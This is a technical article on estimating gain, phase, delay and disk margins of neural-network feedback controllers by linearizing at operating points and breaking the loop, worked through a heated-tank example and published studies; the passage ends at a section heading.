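# Estimating gain, delay and disk margins of neural-network controllers by linearization and loop-breaking

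## Feedback loops and the meaning of their stability margins

A stability margin measures how much a feedback loop can change before it becomes unstable. Engineers have long used stability margins to judge autopilots, disk drives and chemical plants. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) points out that aerospace regulators commonly write their requirements in terms of them. It also notes that neural networks trained by the usual methods carry no guarantee about how the feedback loop will behave, which has limited their use in safety-critical applications.

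A feedback loop consists of a process, also called the plant, and a controller that measures the process and acts on it. Each action changes the process, which changes the next measurement and therefore the next action. A thermostat works this way. According to the textbook chapter that MIT hosts for its introductory control course, feedback makes a system less sensitive to outside disturbances and to variation in its parts, but it can also create oscillation or runaway behaviour in a process that had neither. Even a good thermostat has to switch the heating off slightly early, because the heater and the sensor both lag.

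### A neural network in the controller's place

A neural network can serve as the controller. Training adjusts its weights, often by trial and error in a simulator, until the loop's reward, a number that measures its overall performance, is high. The trained network, called the policy, is a fixed function from measurements to control actions.

Take a heated tank. Each extra kilowatt of heating eventually raises its temperature by 2 °C. The thermometer shows nothing for the first 2 minutes (the dead time), and the temperature then covers about 63 per cent of the change in the next 10 minutes (the time constant). In the notation of control engineering, with time in minutes, the process is P(s) = 2e^(−2s)/(10s + 1). The policy sets the heating u, in kW, from the measured temperature y, in °C:

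u = 70 − 20 tanh((y − 60)/10) − 40 tanh((y − 90)/10)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, so the heating falls from nearly 130 kW in a cold tank to 10 kW in a very hot one. It drops once around 60 °C and then by a larger amount around 90 °C. The controller is a tiny neural network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output. The numbers are invented and small enough to check on a calculator.

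The tank's resting temperature depends on the heat load, which is the heat that cold material carries off as it flows through the tank. With surroundings at 0 °C, the resting temperature in °C is twice the heating minus the load, both in kW. A load of 79.8 kW gives a resting temperature of 60 °C, with the policy supplying 109.8 kW, and a load of 5.1 kW gives 90 °C, with the policy supplying 50.1 kW. A resting temperature of 120 °C requires a negative load of −49.8 kW, meaning that the contents give off heat, as some chemical reactions do. The policy then supplies 10.2 kW. Each of these is an operating point, a condition in which the process and policy both stay constant unless something disturbs them. The policy's curve is steep at 90 °C and almost flat at 120 °C, so a one-degree error changes the heating much more at 90 °C.

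The classical stability tests are for linear systems, in which doubling every input doubles every output. Neural networks are generally nonlinear, so these tests do not apply directly to a loop that contains one, as Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025) note in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*. Deciding whether such a loop settles is in general NP-hard (no efficient method is known), even if the network has a single neuron. For small deviations around an operating point, though, a smooth policy is almost exactly linear, so the linear tests work there. In its documentation for *allmargin*, a function that computes margins, MathWorks likewise tells users to first linearize a simulation model at a particular operating point.

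### Why a loop that works in simulation can oscillate

Suppose the tank is too cool and the policy raises the heating. For two minutes the thermometer shows no effect, so the policy keeps adding heat, even though it may already have added more than enough. The temperature then overshoots, and the policy cuts the heating, again too late. MIT OpenCourseWare's chapter *Stability* gives the rule of thumb that the swings grow if the overcorrection is larger than the original error. Once they reach some limit, such as the heater's full power, they stop growing, and the loop may then oscillate at a constant amplitude indefinitely.

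The gain, or strength of the reaction, determines whether a disturbance dies out, persists or grows. The same chapter gives the example of a loop with three identical lags in series, each with a time constant of one second, and a gain the designer can choose. With a gain of 1, a disturbance dies out. With a gain of 8, the loop oscillates steadily at √3 (about 1.73) radians per second, and with a gain of 64, the oscillation grows exponentially.

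A policy can work well on a simulator with a particular gain and delay but oscillate on a real process where either is slightly larger. A simulator will always differ somewhat from the real process. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) compares measurements from many hard disk drives with the simple model that engineers use to design their controllers. The model fits well up to a certain frequency, above which the drives differ from the model and from one another in both the size and the timing of their response. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) adds that training on the real machine does not remove the problem, because the machine's dynamics may drift and a policy trained on one robot may be deployed on many others that differ within manufacturing tolerances.

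### Cutting the loop

To find out how close a loop is to oscillating, engineers cut it at one signal. They can do this on paper, or get the same effect by injecting a test signal there. The cut point is called the loop break. In the tank, a natural choice is the heating command u.

Zheng (2022), in *Loop transfer functions and Nyquist plot*, describes feeding a sine wave into one side of the cut and observing the signal that arrives at the other. Once the start-up effects have died away, a linear loop returns a sine wave of the same frequency with a different amplitude and a shift in phase (timing). The loop transfer function L gives both changes for every frequency ω. L(jω), where j is the square root of −1, is a complex number whose magnitude is the ratio of the output amplitude to the input amplitude and whose angle is the phase shift.

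A controller normally counteracts the error, so the wave comes back inverted. By convention, L leaves out this inversion. For a linear controller K in a loop that subtracts its feedback, L is the product PK. The tank's policy reduces heating as the temperature rises, so its slope is negative, and L contains the slope with its sign reversed. A sign error here invalidates every later number. The *allmargin* function, for example, assumes negative feedback, so its input for a positive-feedback loop must be −L.

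If L(jω) equals −1 at some frequency, a wave at that frequency arrives at the far side of the cut unchanged once the inversion is put back. When the two ends are joined, the oscillation sustains itself without any input. The rigorous version is the Nyquist criterion: when L has no unstable part, the closed loop is stable if and only if the curve of L(jω), drawn in the complex plane over all frequencies, does not encircle −1.

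The sensitivity function S = 1/(1 + L) describes how the closed loop responds at the break to a signal injected there. If the injected signal is d, the total signal x at the break is d minus the signal Lx that returns around the loop. So x = d − Lx, which gives x = d/(1 + L) = Sd. At frequencies where L is close to −1, S is large, and a small disturbance produces a large swing.

### Gain, phase and delay margins

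Seiler and colleagues define the margins by placing an extra factor f in the loop, so that L becomes fL. With f = 1 nothing has changed, and the loop must be stable to begin with or the margins mean nothing. As f moves away from 1, the loop first loses stability when one of its natural motions stops dying away and continues as a steady oscillation at some frequency ω. That happens when

1 + fL(jω) = 0

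and each margin is the smallest f of one particular kind that solves this equation.

For the gain margins, f is a positive real number g. The upper gain margin is the smallest g above 1 at which the loop becomes unstable, and the lower gain margin is the largest such g below 1. The equation then holds only where L(jω) is a negative real number, which means a phase shift of 180°, and g is 1/|L(jω)| there. If no increase in gain causes instability, the upper margin is infinite, and if no reduction does, the lower margin is zero. The lower margin matters chiefly for processes that are unstable without control. The tank is stable with its heater at a constant setting, so reducing the policy's gain never destabilizes it and its lower gain margin is zero. Engineers often quote gain margins in decibels, 20 log₁₀ g, so a factor of 2 is about 6 dB.

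For the phase margin, f is e^(−jφ), which shifts the wave by an angle φ without changing its size. The equation can then hold only at the crossover frequencies, where |L(jω)| = 1. The phase margin is the smallest shift that turns L into −1 at one of them.

The delay margin is the smallest extra time delay τ that makes the loop unstable. A delay of τ is the factor e^(−jωτ), so it too shifts phase without changing size, but the shift is ωτ, which grows with frequency. With a single crossover frequency ω_c, and a loop whose gain stays below 1 at very high frequencies, the arithmetic is short:

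delay margin = phase margin in radians / ω_c

Seiler and colleagues calculate the classical margins for the loop L(s) = 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10). The gain can rise by a factor of 3.6 before the loop oscillates, at 3.16 radians per second, and the lower gain margin is zero. The phase margin is 29.1° (0.508 radians) at a crossover frequency of 1.78 radians per second. Dividing 0.508 by 1.78 gives a delay margin of 0.285 seconds, the same value that Seiler (2020) reports for this loop in *Robust Stability*, a set of slides for a NASA webcast.

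The extra delay a loop can tolerate is its phase margin in radians divided by its crossover frequency ω_c. The summary of a chapter in O'Reilly's *Process Control* correctly relates the phase margin to the change in time delay that a loop can tolerate, but the phase margin alone does not determine that delay. Mirkin, in *Introduction to Control (00340040) lecture no. 10*, compares two loops, √2/(10s + 1) and √2/(0.1s + 1), which both have a phase margin of 135°. The first crosses over at 0.1 radians per second and can tolerate 23.6 seconds of extra delay, while the second crosses over at 10 radians per second and can tolerate only 0.236 seconds.

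Textbook summaries, FBSwiki's *Frequency Domain Analysis* among them, define each margin at a single crossover frequency. Some loops have several, typically because the process resonates, and Mirkin warns that all of them need checking. At each crossover the quantity to compute is the further lag, in radians, that would bring L round to −1, divided by that crossover's frequency. The delay margin is the smallest of the results. His example is L(s) = 0.1(1 − 2s)/(s(s + 1)(s² + 0.13s + 1)), which has three crossovers:

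| Crossover (radians per second) | Further lag to reach −1 | Delay that produces it (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 72° | 12.2 |
| 0.94 | 296° | 5.5 |
| 1.04 | 221° | 3.7 |

The delay margin is 3.7 seconds. Using only the first crossover would give a value more than three times as large, even though the phase margin there is a third of that at the crossover that sets the true limit. A loop that becomes unstable as delay grows can also become stable again at a longer delay. Mirkin shows a loop that is stable with no delay, unstable with a delay of 1, stable again at 5 and unstable at 11. A single successful test with a long delay therefore doesn't show that the loop is stable at shorter ones.

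Unlike all of these, a disk margin covers simultaneous changes in gain and phase, each small enough that the loop would remain stable if it occurred alone.

### Why a high reward does not bring a margin

A policy that earns a near-maximal reward need not have a decent stability margin. The reward averages how the loop behaves on the process in the simulator. It does not account for how the loop would behave on a process with 5 per cent more gain, unless someone includes such processes in the average.

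Control theorists met the problem in the 1970s in an idealized setting called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. The process is linear, random noise disturbs both the process and the measurements, and the controller must minimize a quadratic penalty on deviations and control effort. The optimal controller is known exactly. It estimates the state of the process from the noisy measurements and multiplies the estimate by fixed gains. If the controller could measure the whole state directly, optimality would guarantee a phase margin of at least 60°. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no margin is guaranteed when the controller has to work from partial, noisy measurements.

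Doyle's proof is a counterexample with two states, one input and one measurement. Let m be the true gain at the process input divided by the gain that the controller's designer assumed, so that m = 1 means a perfect model. The polynomial that determines the closed loop's stability has the constant term 1 + (1 − m)df, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) grows with the intensity σ of the process noise and f = 2 + √(4 + q) grows with the weight q that the cost puts on deviations (this f is unrelated to the factor f above). The loop is stable only if this term is positive, so m must stay below 1 + 1/(df). That limit approaches 1 as q and σ grow. Even when both are near zero, d and f are each about 4, and a gain increase of more than 1/16, or about 6 per cent, makes the loop unstable. Doyle's process is unstable without control, but he adds that it is easy to construct stable processes whose margins also vanish.

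Venkataraman and Seiler applied the example to reinforcement learning, which trains most neural-network policies by trial and error, using a reward. LQG is a special case of reinforcement learning in which the reward is minus the cost. They took a sampled version of Doyle's process, with q and σ both set to 1,000, and searched for a policy by following the gradient of the reward from 30,000 random starting points.

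| Controller | Lower gain margin | Upper gain margin | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact LQG optimum | 0.980 | 1.0007 | 0.07° |
| Best policy found by reward | 0.963 | 1.011 | 0.33° |

The trained policy came within about 8 per cent of the best possible cost, but a gain increase of just over 1 per cent would make its loop unstable. Venkataraman and Seiler simplified the training in two ways. They used a linear policy with four adjustable numbers, far fewer than a neural network would have, and they computed the reward exactly instead of estimating it from simulated runs, as ordinary training would. Neither simplification explains the thin margins, because the exact optimum has even thinner ones. They then widened the margins by randomly perturbing the process input during training.

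Doyle's example is extreme and does not show that most policies trained by reward are close to instability. A different reward or different noise may well produce a comfortable margin, but an engineer cannot tell from the reward which case applies. The tank's policy also works from a single measurement, and a good score in the simulator would leave its margins at 60, 90 and 120 °C unknown. Doyle advised LQG designers to test the margins of each specific design.

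## Choosing operating points and computing the policy's Jacobian

Because a policy's slope differs between operating points, a margin applies only to the point where the engineer calculated it. The engineer therefore chooses a set of operating points and solves for the steady state of process and policy at each. The engineer then computes the policy's Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of its outputs with respect to its inputs, at each steady state. The tank's policy has one input and one output, so its Jacobian is a single slope, whose size is the local gain.

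### Covering the operating range

Engineers who study electricity grids already work this way. *Small-Signal Stability Manifolds in Converter-Dominated Power Systems* (2026) describes the procedure for grids with many electronic power converters. The engineer uses a power-flow calculation to find a feasible steady condition, with consistent voltages, power flows and controller states, and linearizes the grid there. Repeating this for other loads, network layouts and generation schedules gives a separate linear model for each condition.

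The spacing of the operating points matters with a neural network because the slope can change a lot over a short distance. For the tank, evenly spaced points at 45, 75 and 105 °C have local gains of about 0.36, 1.08 and 0.72 kW per °C, but they miss the steepest part of the curve, at 90 °C, where the gain is 4.02. Finding a slope takes very little computation, so it makes sense to scan the tank's policy at every degree first. The operating points should then include the peaks and flat stretches of the slope, the ends of the range, and any condition where the process itself behaves differently. A policy with a dozen inputs has too many combinations to scan, so logged operating data is a better source of candidate points.

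### Solving for the steady state

If π(y) is the tank's policy and w the heat load, the resting temperature must satisfy

y = 2(π(y) − w)

As y rises, the left side rises and the right side falls, so there is exactly one solution for each load. Other loops may have several solutions or none, so the solver needs several starting guesses.

Newton's method follows the slope of the mismatch r(y) = y − 2(π(y) − w) to zero. With a load of 5.1 kW and a first guess of 85 °C, it reaches 90.72 °C after one step and 90.00 °C after two. With a first guess of 120 °C, it never converges, because the policy is so flat there that the method jumps to 18 °C, then to 249 °C, and keeps jumping between about 10 and 250 °C. Damped Newton methods avoid this by shortening any step that would increase the mismatch.

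Abuduweili and Liu (2026), in *Making Koopman Control Guarantees Hold on Robots*, used damped Newton steps to find the resting states of learned controllers on simulated pendulums, cart-poles and robot arms. They accepted a solution only if the control input was strictly inside its limits and the state lay within the 95th percentile of the training data. For a hanging double pendulum, the search found no acceptable resting state with any of their 20 trained controllers.

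The test against actuator limits matters because a loop can settle with its actuator at a limit. Suppose the tank's heater could deliver only 100 kW. With a load of 79.8 kW, the tank would settle at 40.4 °C, where the policy commands 129 kW but the heater supplies 100 kW. A small change in the command would not affect the tank, so the loop is effectively open at that point, whatever the network's slope.

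Many policies also receive the accumulated error as an input. Such a loop can be in equilibrium only where the error is zero, so the temperature is known in advance and the solver has to find the accumulated error that produces enough heating to hold that temperature.

As a last check, the engineer can run the full simulation from the computed point. If the state drifts away, either the solution is wrong or the operating point is unstable.

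### Fixing the function to linearize

The function to linearize includes everything between the sensor reading and the command that reaches the actuator, which is rarely the same as the network in the training code. Reinforcement learning often explores by sampling each action around a mean, while the deployed policy usually applies the mean itself. When it does, the Jacobian should be computed for the mean action, including any squashing function applied to it.

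Scaling is an easy place to go wrong. Networks train better on inputs and outputs of moderate size, so the code usually normalizes measurements by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, and rescales the network's output to physical units. The tank's policy could take the normalized input v = (y − 75)/15 and produce the output

a = −(1/3) tanh(1.5v + 1.5) − (2/3) tanh(1.5v − 1.5)

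from which the heating is u = 70 + 60a. This is the same policy as before, written differently. At 90 °C, v = 1 and the slope of a with respect to v is −1.005. To get kW per °C, the engineer must multiply by 60 and divide by 15, which gives −4.02. Anyone who took the slope from the bare network would underestimate the loop gain by a factor of four.

Training code often keeps updating the mean and standard deviation as data arrives, so the engineer has to freeze both at their deployed values. If the standard deviation fell from 15 to 12, the slope at the same network input would rise by a quarter.

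Clipping has a slope of one inside its limits and zero outside, so it does not change the linear model at an operating point well inside them. A rate limit also has no effect if signals are small enough. A sine wave of amplitude A and frequency ω has a peak rate of Aω, and the linear model holds only while that stays below the limit. A filter changes the linear model at any signal size. If the tank's thermometer reading passed through a smoothing filter with a time constant of 1 minute, L would gain the factor 1/(s + 1), which does not appear in the network's derivatives.

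Some learned policies include a conventional control law, such as the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) layer in *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024). PID, the standard industrial control law, adds up multiples of the error, its accumulated value and its rate of change. If a network adjusts those multiples based on the measurements, the product rule adds a term to the policy's slope for the changing multiples. That term need not vanish at rest, because the accumulated error is generally not zero there. *Reinforcement learning based automatic tuning of PID controllers* (van Niekerk, le Roux and Craig, 2025) uses learning only to choose the settings of an ordinary PID controller for grinding-mill circuits. With its settings fixed, that controller is already linear apart from its limits.

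The analysis also has to use the right process, because a controller can be stable on a learned model but unstable on the plant. Abuduweili and Liu studied controllers in which a trained network, the encoder, converts the measured state into a longer list of numbers. A learned linear model predicts how that list evolves, and the designer calculates the feedback gain from the model. On four simulated systems that fall over without control, all 40 controllers trained in the standard way were stable on their learned models but unstable at their targets on the simulated plants. In one case, the model predicted recovery from a tilt of 0.6°, but the plant fell.

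The two loops differ because the learned model feeds back its own predictions, while in deployment the plant produces each new state and the encoder processes it. Accurate prediction did not guarantee stability either. On one cart-pole, two training methods gave almost the same prediction error over 14 steps (0.013 and 0.012), but all ten controllers from one method were unstable and all ten from the other were stable. When Abuduweili and Liu forced the learned model to match the plant's estimated slopes at the target, all 40 controllers stabilized the plant. The plant's slopes should therefore come from the plant itself or the best available simulator, and never from a model inside the controller.

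### Policies with memory

A policy that uses past information has dynamics of its own, and a single matrix of slopes can't describe it. Let q be whatever the policy carries over from one time step to the next. For small deviations from the operating point, the policy then has the linear form

q(k+1) = A q(k) + B y(k)
u(k) = C q(k) + D y(k)

where k counts time steps and A, B, C and D are matrices of slopes. Its contribution to L, with the sign reversed as usual, is −[C(zI − A)⁻¹B + D]. Here I is the identity matrix and z = e^(jωT), where T is the time between steps. A policy without memory has only the D term.

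The most common kind of memory is a stack of recent measurements. *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping* (2025), for instance, describes a policy whose input layer is a dilated convolution, which combines samples spaced at intervals in time. With a stack, q holds the older measurements, and each has its own slope. Suppose a version of the tank's policy used the last two readings, with slopes of −6 and +2. A lasting rise of 1 °C would reduce the heating by 4 kW, just as a single slope of −4 would. But if the reading alternated at every step between 1 °C above and 1 °C below its operating point, the heating would swing 8 kW either side of its own. Adding up the slopes therefore gives the right gain only for slow changes.

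Other policies output a change in the action, so that u(k) = u(k−1) + g y(k) near the operating point. The policy's memory is then the previous action, with A = C = 1 and B = D = g. This makes the policy an integrator, which keeps adjusting the action as long as an error remains. Its gain therefore grows without limit as the signal frequency approaches zero, however small g is. If the network also receives the previous action as an input, its slope with respect to that input adds to A and may turn the integrator into an ordinary lag.

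In a recurrent network, q is the hidden state, a set of internal numbers that the network updates at each step. The hidden state must also be at rest, so the steady-state calculation has to solve for it along with the process's steady state. One way is to hold the measurement constant and run the network until its hidden state settles. The network maps the current hidden state and measurement to the next hidden state and action, and the four blocks of this map's Jacobian are A, B, C and D.

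### The chain rule

A multilayer network alternates two operations. Layer i multiplies the previous layer's outputs by a matrix of weights W_i and adds constants to get p_i, then applies an activation function σ, such as tanh, to each element of p_i. A small change in the input passes through every layer in turn. Each layer multiplies it by the weights and then by the slope of σ at the current value of p_i. For a network with n hidden layers and a linear output layer, the chain rule gives

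J = W_(n+1) D_n W_n … D_1 W_1

where D_i is a diagonal matrix with the slopes σ′(p_i) on its diagonal. The input scaling multiplies this product on the right and the output scaling multiplies it on the left. Only the D matrices depend on the operating point.

The tank's network is small enough to work through by hand. Its two hidden neurons receive (y − 60)/10 and (y − 90)/10, so both input weights are 0.1, and its output weights are −20 and −40. The slope of tanh p is 1 − tanh² p, which equals 1 at p = 0, 0.00987 at p = ±3 and 0.00002 at p = 6. At 90 °C the neurons receive 3 and 0, and the slope is

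(−20)(0.00987)(0.1) + (−40)(1)(0.1) = −0.020 − 4.000 = −4.02 kW per °C

| Operating point | From the first neuron | From the second neuron | Slope (kW per °C) | Local gain, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | −2.000 | −0.039 | −2.04 | 2 |
| 90 °C | −0.020 | −4.000 | −4.02 | 4 |
| 120 °C | −0.00005 | −0.039 | −0.04 | 0.04 |

The gain at 90 °C is about a hundred times the gain at 120 °C, with the same weights throughout.

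*Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) treats individual entries of the Jacobian as local feedback gains. These are the slope of the outer policy's pitch-rate request with respect to the outer tracking error, and the slope of the inner policy's control command with respect to the inner tracking error. Adding a low-pass filter during training raised both gains because it prolonged exploration, and tracking became more accurate. These two entries are useful for comparing controllers, but computing a margin requires the slopes for all the inputs that respond to the action, since each one is a path around the loop.

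Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *An Improved Deep Reinforcement Learning Control Strategy for Traction Dual Rectifiers*, derived the chain-rule formula for the Jacobian of a policy that controls the power converters of a high-speed train. They used it in Krasovskii's test, under which the loop is stable if −(JᵀP + PJ) is positive definite, where J is the Jacobian of the whole loop and P is a positive definite matrix the engineer chooses. They argued that suitable weights exist because training can adjust the weights until the slopes satisfy the test, but they reported no slopes for the network they trained. Their Jacobian covered two errors but left out the accumulated errors that the policy also receives. Their simulations went well, but it is still unknown whether the trained policy passes the test.

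Knowing a network's structure does not replace computing its Jacobian. For example, *Approximating velocity fields with planted point attractors via Neural-ODE for classification purposes* (2026) builds networks whose equilibria are set by design, though for classification rather than control. One of the trainable matrices affects whether those equilibria are stable without moving them.

### Automatic differentiation and finite differences

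Software for training neural networks can compute derivatives by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule and is exact apart from rounding. *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (2026) points out that in machine learning, the derivative of a trained model usually means the derivative with respect to its weights, which is needed for training. Stability depends on the derivative with respect to the inputs, so engineers new to automatic differentiation should check which one they are getting.

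The alternative is to nudge the input and see how much the output moves. The central difference

[π(y + h) − π(y − h)] / 2h

needs only the ability to run the policy, so it works on compiled code in the actual controller. The difficulty is the choice of the step h. If h is too large, the curve bends within the step. At 90 °C, a step of 1 °C gives −4.007, close to the true −4.020, but a step of 10 °C gives −3.08. If h is too small, rounding takes over. Single-precision arithmetic, which many networks use, stores numbers near 90 at intervals of about 0.000008. A step of 0.00001 °C is barely larger than that, and the computed slope comes out roughly a quarter too small.

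The bending error is proportional to h² and the rounding error to 1/h. If M is the size of the policy's third derivative and δ is the rounding error in its output, the total error is smallest at about h = (3δ/M)^(1/3). For the tank at 90 °C, M is 0.079 and δ is about 0.000002 kW, so the best step is about 0.04 °C, which keeps the error in the slope below 0.0001. M is usually unknown, so the engineer can instead halve and double the step to find a range where the slope stops changing, and take the value from the middle of that range.

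Computing the Jacobian both by automatic differentiation in the training software and by finite differences on the deployed controller is worth the small effort. The two results should agree. If they do not, the most likely causes are a missing scale factor or an input in the wrong order.

A third method, the complex-step derivative, adds a tiny imaginary number jh to the input and divides the imaginary part of the output by h. This avoids the subtraction that makes small steps inaccurate. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to calculate how a learned pendulum controller's behaviour depends on the parameters of the pendulum model. The method requires an analytic function and code that accepts complex numbers, so it works with tanh but not with clipping.

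A straight-line fit to many points can be more useful than an exact derivative where the function is noisy or has kinks. *Stochastic Multiple Shooting Trajectory Optimization via Sequential Local Policy Evaluation* (2026) randomly perturbs a process's state and input around a nominal value and fits the linear model by least squares. Abuduweili and Liu used a similar fit to estimate the plant's slopes from recorded data, giving nearby samples more weight. They compared the estimates with finite differences on the simulator for 129 trained controllers, and the median error in the closed loop's largest eigenvalue magnitude was 0.0002.

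The accuracy needed in the stability calculation depends on the loop. Eigenvalues change continuously with the entries of a matrix, and *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2024) uses this to argue that a policy is locally stable if its Jacobian is close enough to the optimal linear gain. The paper assumes this closeness, which can be a strict requirement. Some of the controllers that Abuduweili and Liu tested had gain matrices as large as 6,300, which can turn a small error in the Jacobian into a large one in the closed loop.

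### Checking the slope at working signal sizes

A correct derivative may still be a poor description of the policy over the errors that occur in service. To check, the engineer moves the input away from the operating point by realistic amounts and compares the change in the policy's output with the slope times the change in input. For the tank, the increases in heating as the temperature falls are:

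| Fall in temperature | At 90 °C: linear prediction (kW) | At 90 °C: policy (kW) | At 120 °C: linear prediction (kW) | At 120 °C: policy (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 8.04 | 7.94 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 5 °C | 20.1 | 18.7 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 10 °C | 40.2 | 31.1 | 0.40 | 1.24 |

If the temperature normally stays within 2 °C of its resting value, the slope at 90 °C is accurate to about 1 per cent. The slope at 120 °C is 20 per cent too small for a change of that size, and for a fall of 10 °C the policy reacts three times as strongly as the slope predicts. The check has to cover both directions, because a rise of 10 °C from 120 °C produces less than half the predicted reaction. The acceptable error is a matter of judgement, but an engineer who expects swings of 10 °C should not rely on the value of 0.04.

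A policy with several inputs needs combined movements as well as movements of one input at a time, because the inputs move together in service. For example, a temperature cannot rise for long without its accumulated error rising too. Recorded data from the running loop supplies realistic combinations. ReLU activations output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged, so the slope of a ReLU network is constant until a neuron switches on or off. The distance to the nearest switch therefore also matters. The smallest distance Abuduweili and Liu measured was about 0.00001.

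The linearization of the whole loop is also worth checking. For a loop that runs in discrete time steps, an operating point is locally stable if every eigenvalue of the closed loop's Jacobian has a magnitude below 1. Abuduweili and Liu tested this against the full nonlinear simulation, including actuator limits. They pushed each loop slightly away from rest, once along the dominant eigenvector and four times in random directions, and ran it for up to 3,000 steps. They counted the loop as stable if the disturbance shrank tenfold and unstable if it grew a hundredfold. The simulation agreed with the eigenvalues in all 146 cases, across six systems, that met one of these criteria.

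The linearization's agreement with the nonlinear loop for small perturbations does not extend to large ones. *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (2026) analyses a loop whose state is the error, its accumulated value and its rate of change. With one set of gains the eigenvalue magnitudes are 0.91, 0.71 and 0.71, so the loop is locally stable, but it diverges from an initial error of −3 because a quadratic term in the process outgrows the feedback. *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses* (2026) therefore combines the eigenvalue test with runs of the nonlinear process, a simulated arm, from eight initial states scaled to tip displacements from 2 to 80 cm.

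### Eigenvalues of networks that fly a quadcopter

*On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations* (Izzo, Tailor and Vasileiou, 2018), from the European Space Agency, is an early and unusually complete example of these steps used together. The system is a simulated quadcopter that moves in a vertical plane, with five states (two positions, two velocities and a tilt angle) and two controls (thrust and pitch rate). Izzo and colleagues computed optimal flights to a hover at the origin from 200,000 random starting conditions and took 59 points from each. They then trained 27 networks to imitate the optimal controls at those 11.8 million points. The networks had one to nine hidden layers of 50, 100 or 200 neurons, and all used smooth activation functions to avoid the problems ReLU kinks cause for derivatives.

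Optimal flights arrive at the hover point, the origin, with different controls, so the data contained contradictory actions for the same state. Before training, Izzo and colleagues replaced all of these actions with the thrust that exactly balances gravity, about 42 per cent of the maximum. The trained networks still hovered between 0.001 and 0.01 away from the origin, so Izzo and colleagues solved for the actual resting points and shifted the coordinates before linearizing.

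They obtained the networks' Jacobians by automatic differentiation and split the closed loop's Jacobian into two parts:

A = A_s + A_N

A_s contains the slopes of the process with its controls held fixed. A_N is the effect of the controls on the process multiplied by the policy's Jacobian. In continuous time the loop is locally stable if every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part, and this held for all 27 networks. Each loop's slowest motion took between 0.59 and 2.54 seconds to decay to a tenth of its initial size. Three loops did not oscillate, and the others oscillated with periods between 0.54 and 8.34 seconds.

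Networks that imitated the optimal control more accurately did not make the loop settle faster. Going from one hidden layer to several cut the average imitation error from about 0.03 to between 0.006 and 0.008 for most networks, but the decay times and periods showed no clear relation to network size. Izzo and colleagues suggest this is because the imitation error is an average over the whole flight range, and because the optimal control jumps at the target, where a smooth network cannot follow it. So neither a network's training error nor the behaviour of a similar network can replace the calculation. The result covers only one process at one operating point, and Izzo and colleagues tested the loops with the same equations that had generated the training data.

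Izzo and colleagues also went beyond the first-order slopes by expanding the final state of a 4-metre sideways flight, under one of the networks, to seventh order in the initial state. They estimated that the quadcopter would still reach the hover from any initial state within about 0.1 of the nominal one, in the mixed units of the five states. *High-order expansion of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations flows* (2025) later applied such expansions to a drone racing through a gate and calculated a 0.981 probability that it would pass within 10 cm of the gate's centre.

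If the tank had no dead time, the same split would give A_s = −0.1 per minute and an effect of 0.2 °C per minute for each kW. At 90 °C the single eigenvalue would be −0.1 + 0.2 × (−4.02) = −0.90 per minute, so a disturbance would fade with a time constant of just over a minute, and a higher gain would only make it fade faster. This eigenvalue doesn't reflect the upper limit that the tank's dead time puts on the gain. Izzo and colleagues therefore also calculated how much delay each of their loops could tolerate.

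## Breaking the linearized loop to find gain and delay margins

To find the margins at an operating point, the engineer combines the policy's slopes, which describe only the controller, with a linear model of the process and checks that the closed loop is stable. The engineer then breaks the loop at one signal and calculates how much extra gain or delay at that point would make the closed loop oscillate steadily.

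### Joining the policy to a linear process model

If the process has known equations, the engineer can differentiate them at the operating point, as Izzo and colleagues did for the quadcopter. If only a simulator is available, software can linearize it numerically. NASA's *Robust Control Design and Analysis* (2025), a workshop course, does this for a nonlinear aircraft model after marking the signals at which to break the loop. Before computing margins, the course reverses the sign of the linearized response to match the negative-feedback convention.

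Without equations or a simulator, the engineer has to identify the model from a test. For the tank, the engineer could hold the heating constant, then raise it by 5 kW and record the temperature. A final rise of 10 °C gives the gain of 2 °C per kW, and the timing of the rise gives the dead time and the time constant. The test has to start at the operating point and stay close to it, and it works only if the process is stable when the heating is constant.

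A process with several signals has the linear form x′ = Ax + Bu, y = Cx, where x is the state, x′ is its rate of change, and x, u and y are all deviations from the operating point. A policy without memory has the linear form u = Jy, where J is its Jacobian in physical units, so the closed loop is x′ = (A + BJC)x. J already includes the sign of the feedback. If the policy has memory, the engineer appends its stored values to x.

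The tank has one signal each way and a dead time, so it is easier to write its loop transfer function directly:

L(s) = K e^(−2s)/(10s + 1)

The loop gain K is the process gain, 2, multiplied by the policy's local gain. With the rounded local gains, K is 4 at 60 °C, 8 at 90 °C and 0.08 at 120 °C.

### Checking the unperturbed loop

The usual formulas produce plausible margins even when the unperturbed loop is unstable. In a MathWorks example, L(s) = (s − 0.001)/(s³ + 2s²), *allmargin* returns a phase margin of 76° and a delay margin of 2.7 seconds, although the closed loop is unstable. The instability grows with a time constant of about 1,000 seconds, so a one-minute simulation would probably not reveal it. The function also returns a stability flag, which the engineer should check first. It can't generally determine stability from measured frequency responses, so for those the engineer needs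 other evidence, such as a long run of the real loop.

Errors in a process model estimated from data could also change the conclusion about stability, but Abuduweili and Liu give a condition that rules this out. Let M be the estimated closed-loop matrix of a discrete-time loop. If the true matrix differs from M by less than the smallest real-valued change that would put an eigenvalue of M on the unit circle, both matrices have the same number of unstable eigenvalues. The difference between the matrices is the error in the process's slopes with respect to its state, minus the product of the error in its slopes with respect to the control input and the policy's feedback gain. A high-gain policy therefore requires a more accurate model of how the control input affects the process.

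### Choosing where to break the loop

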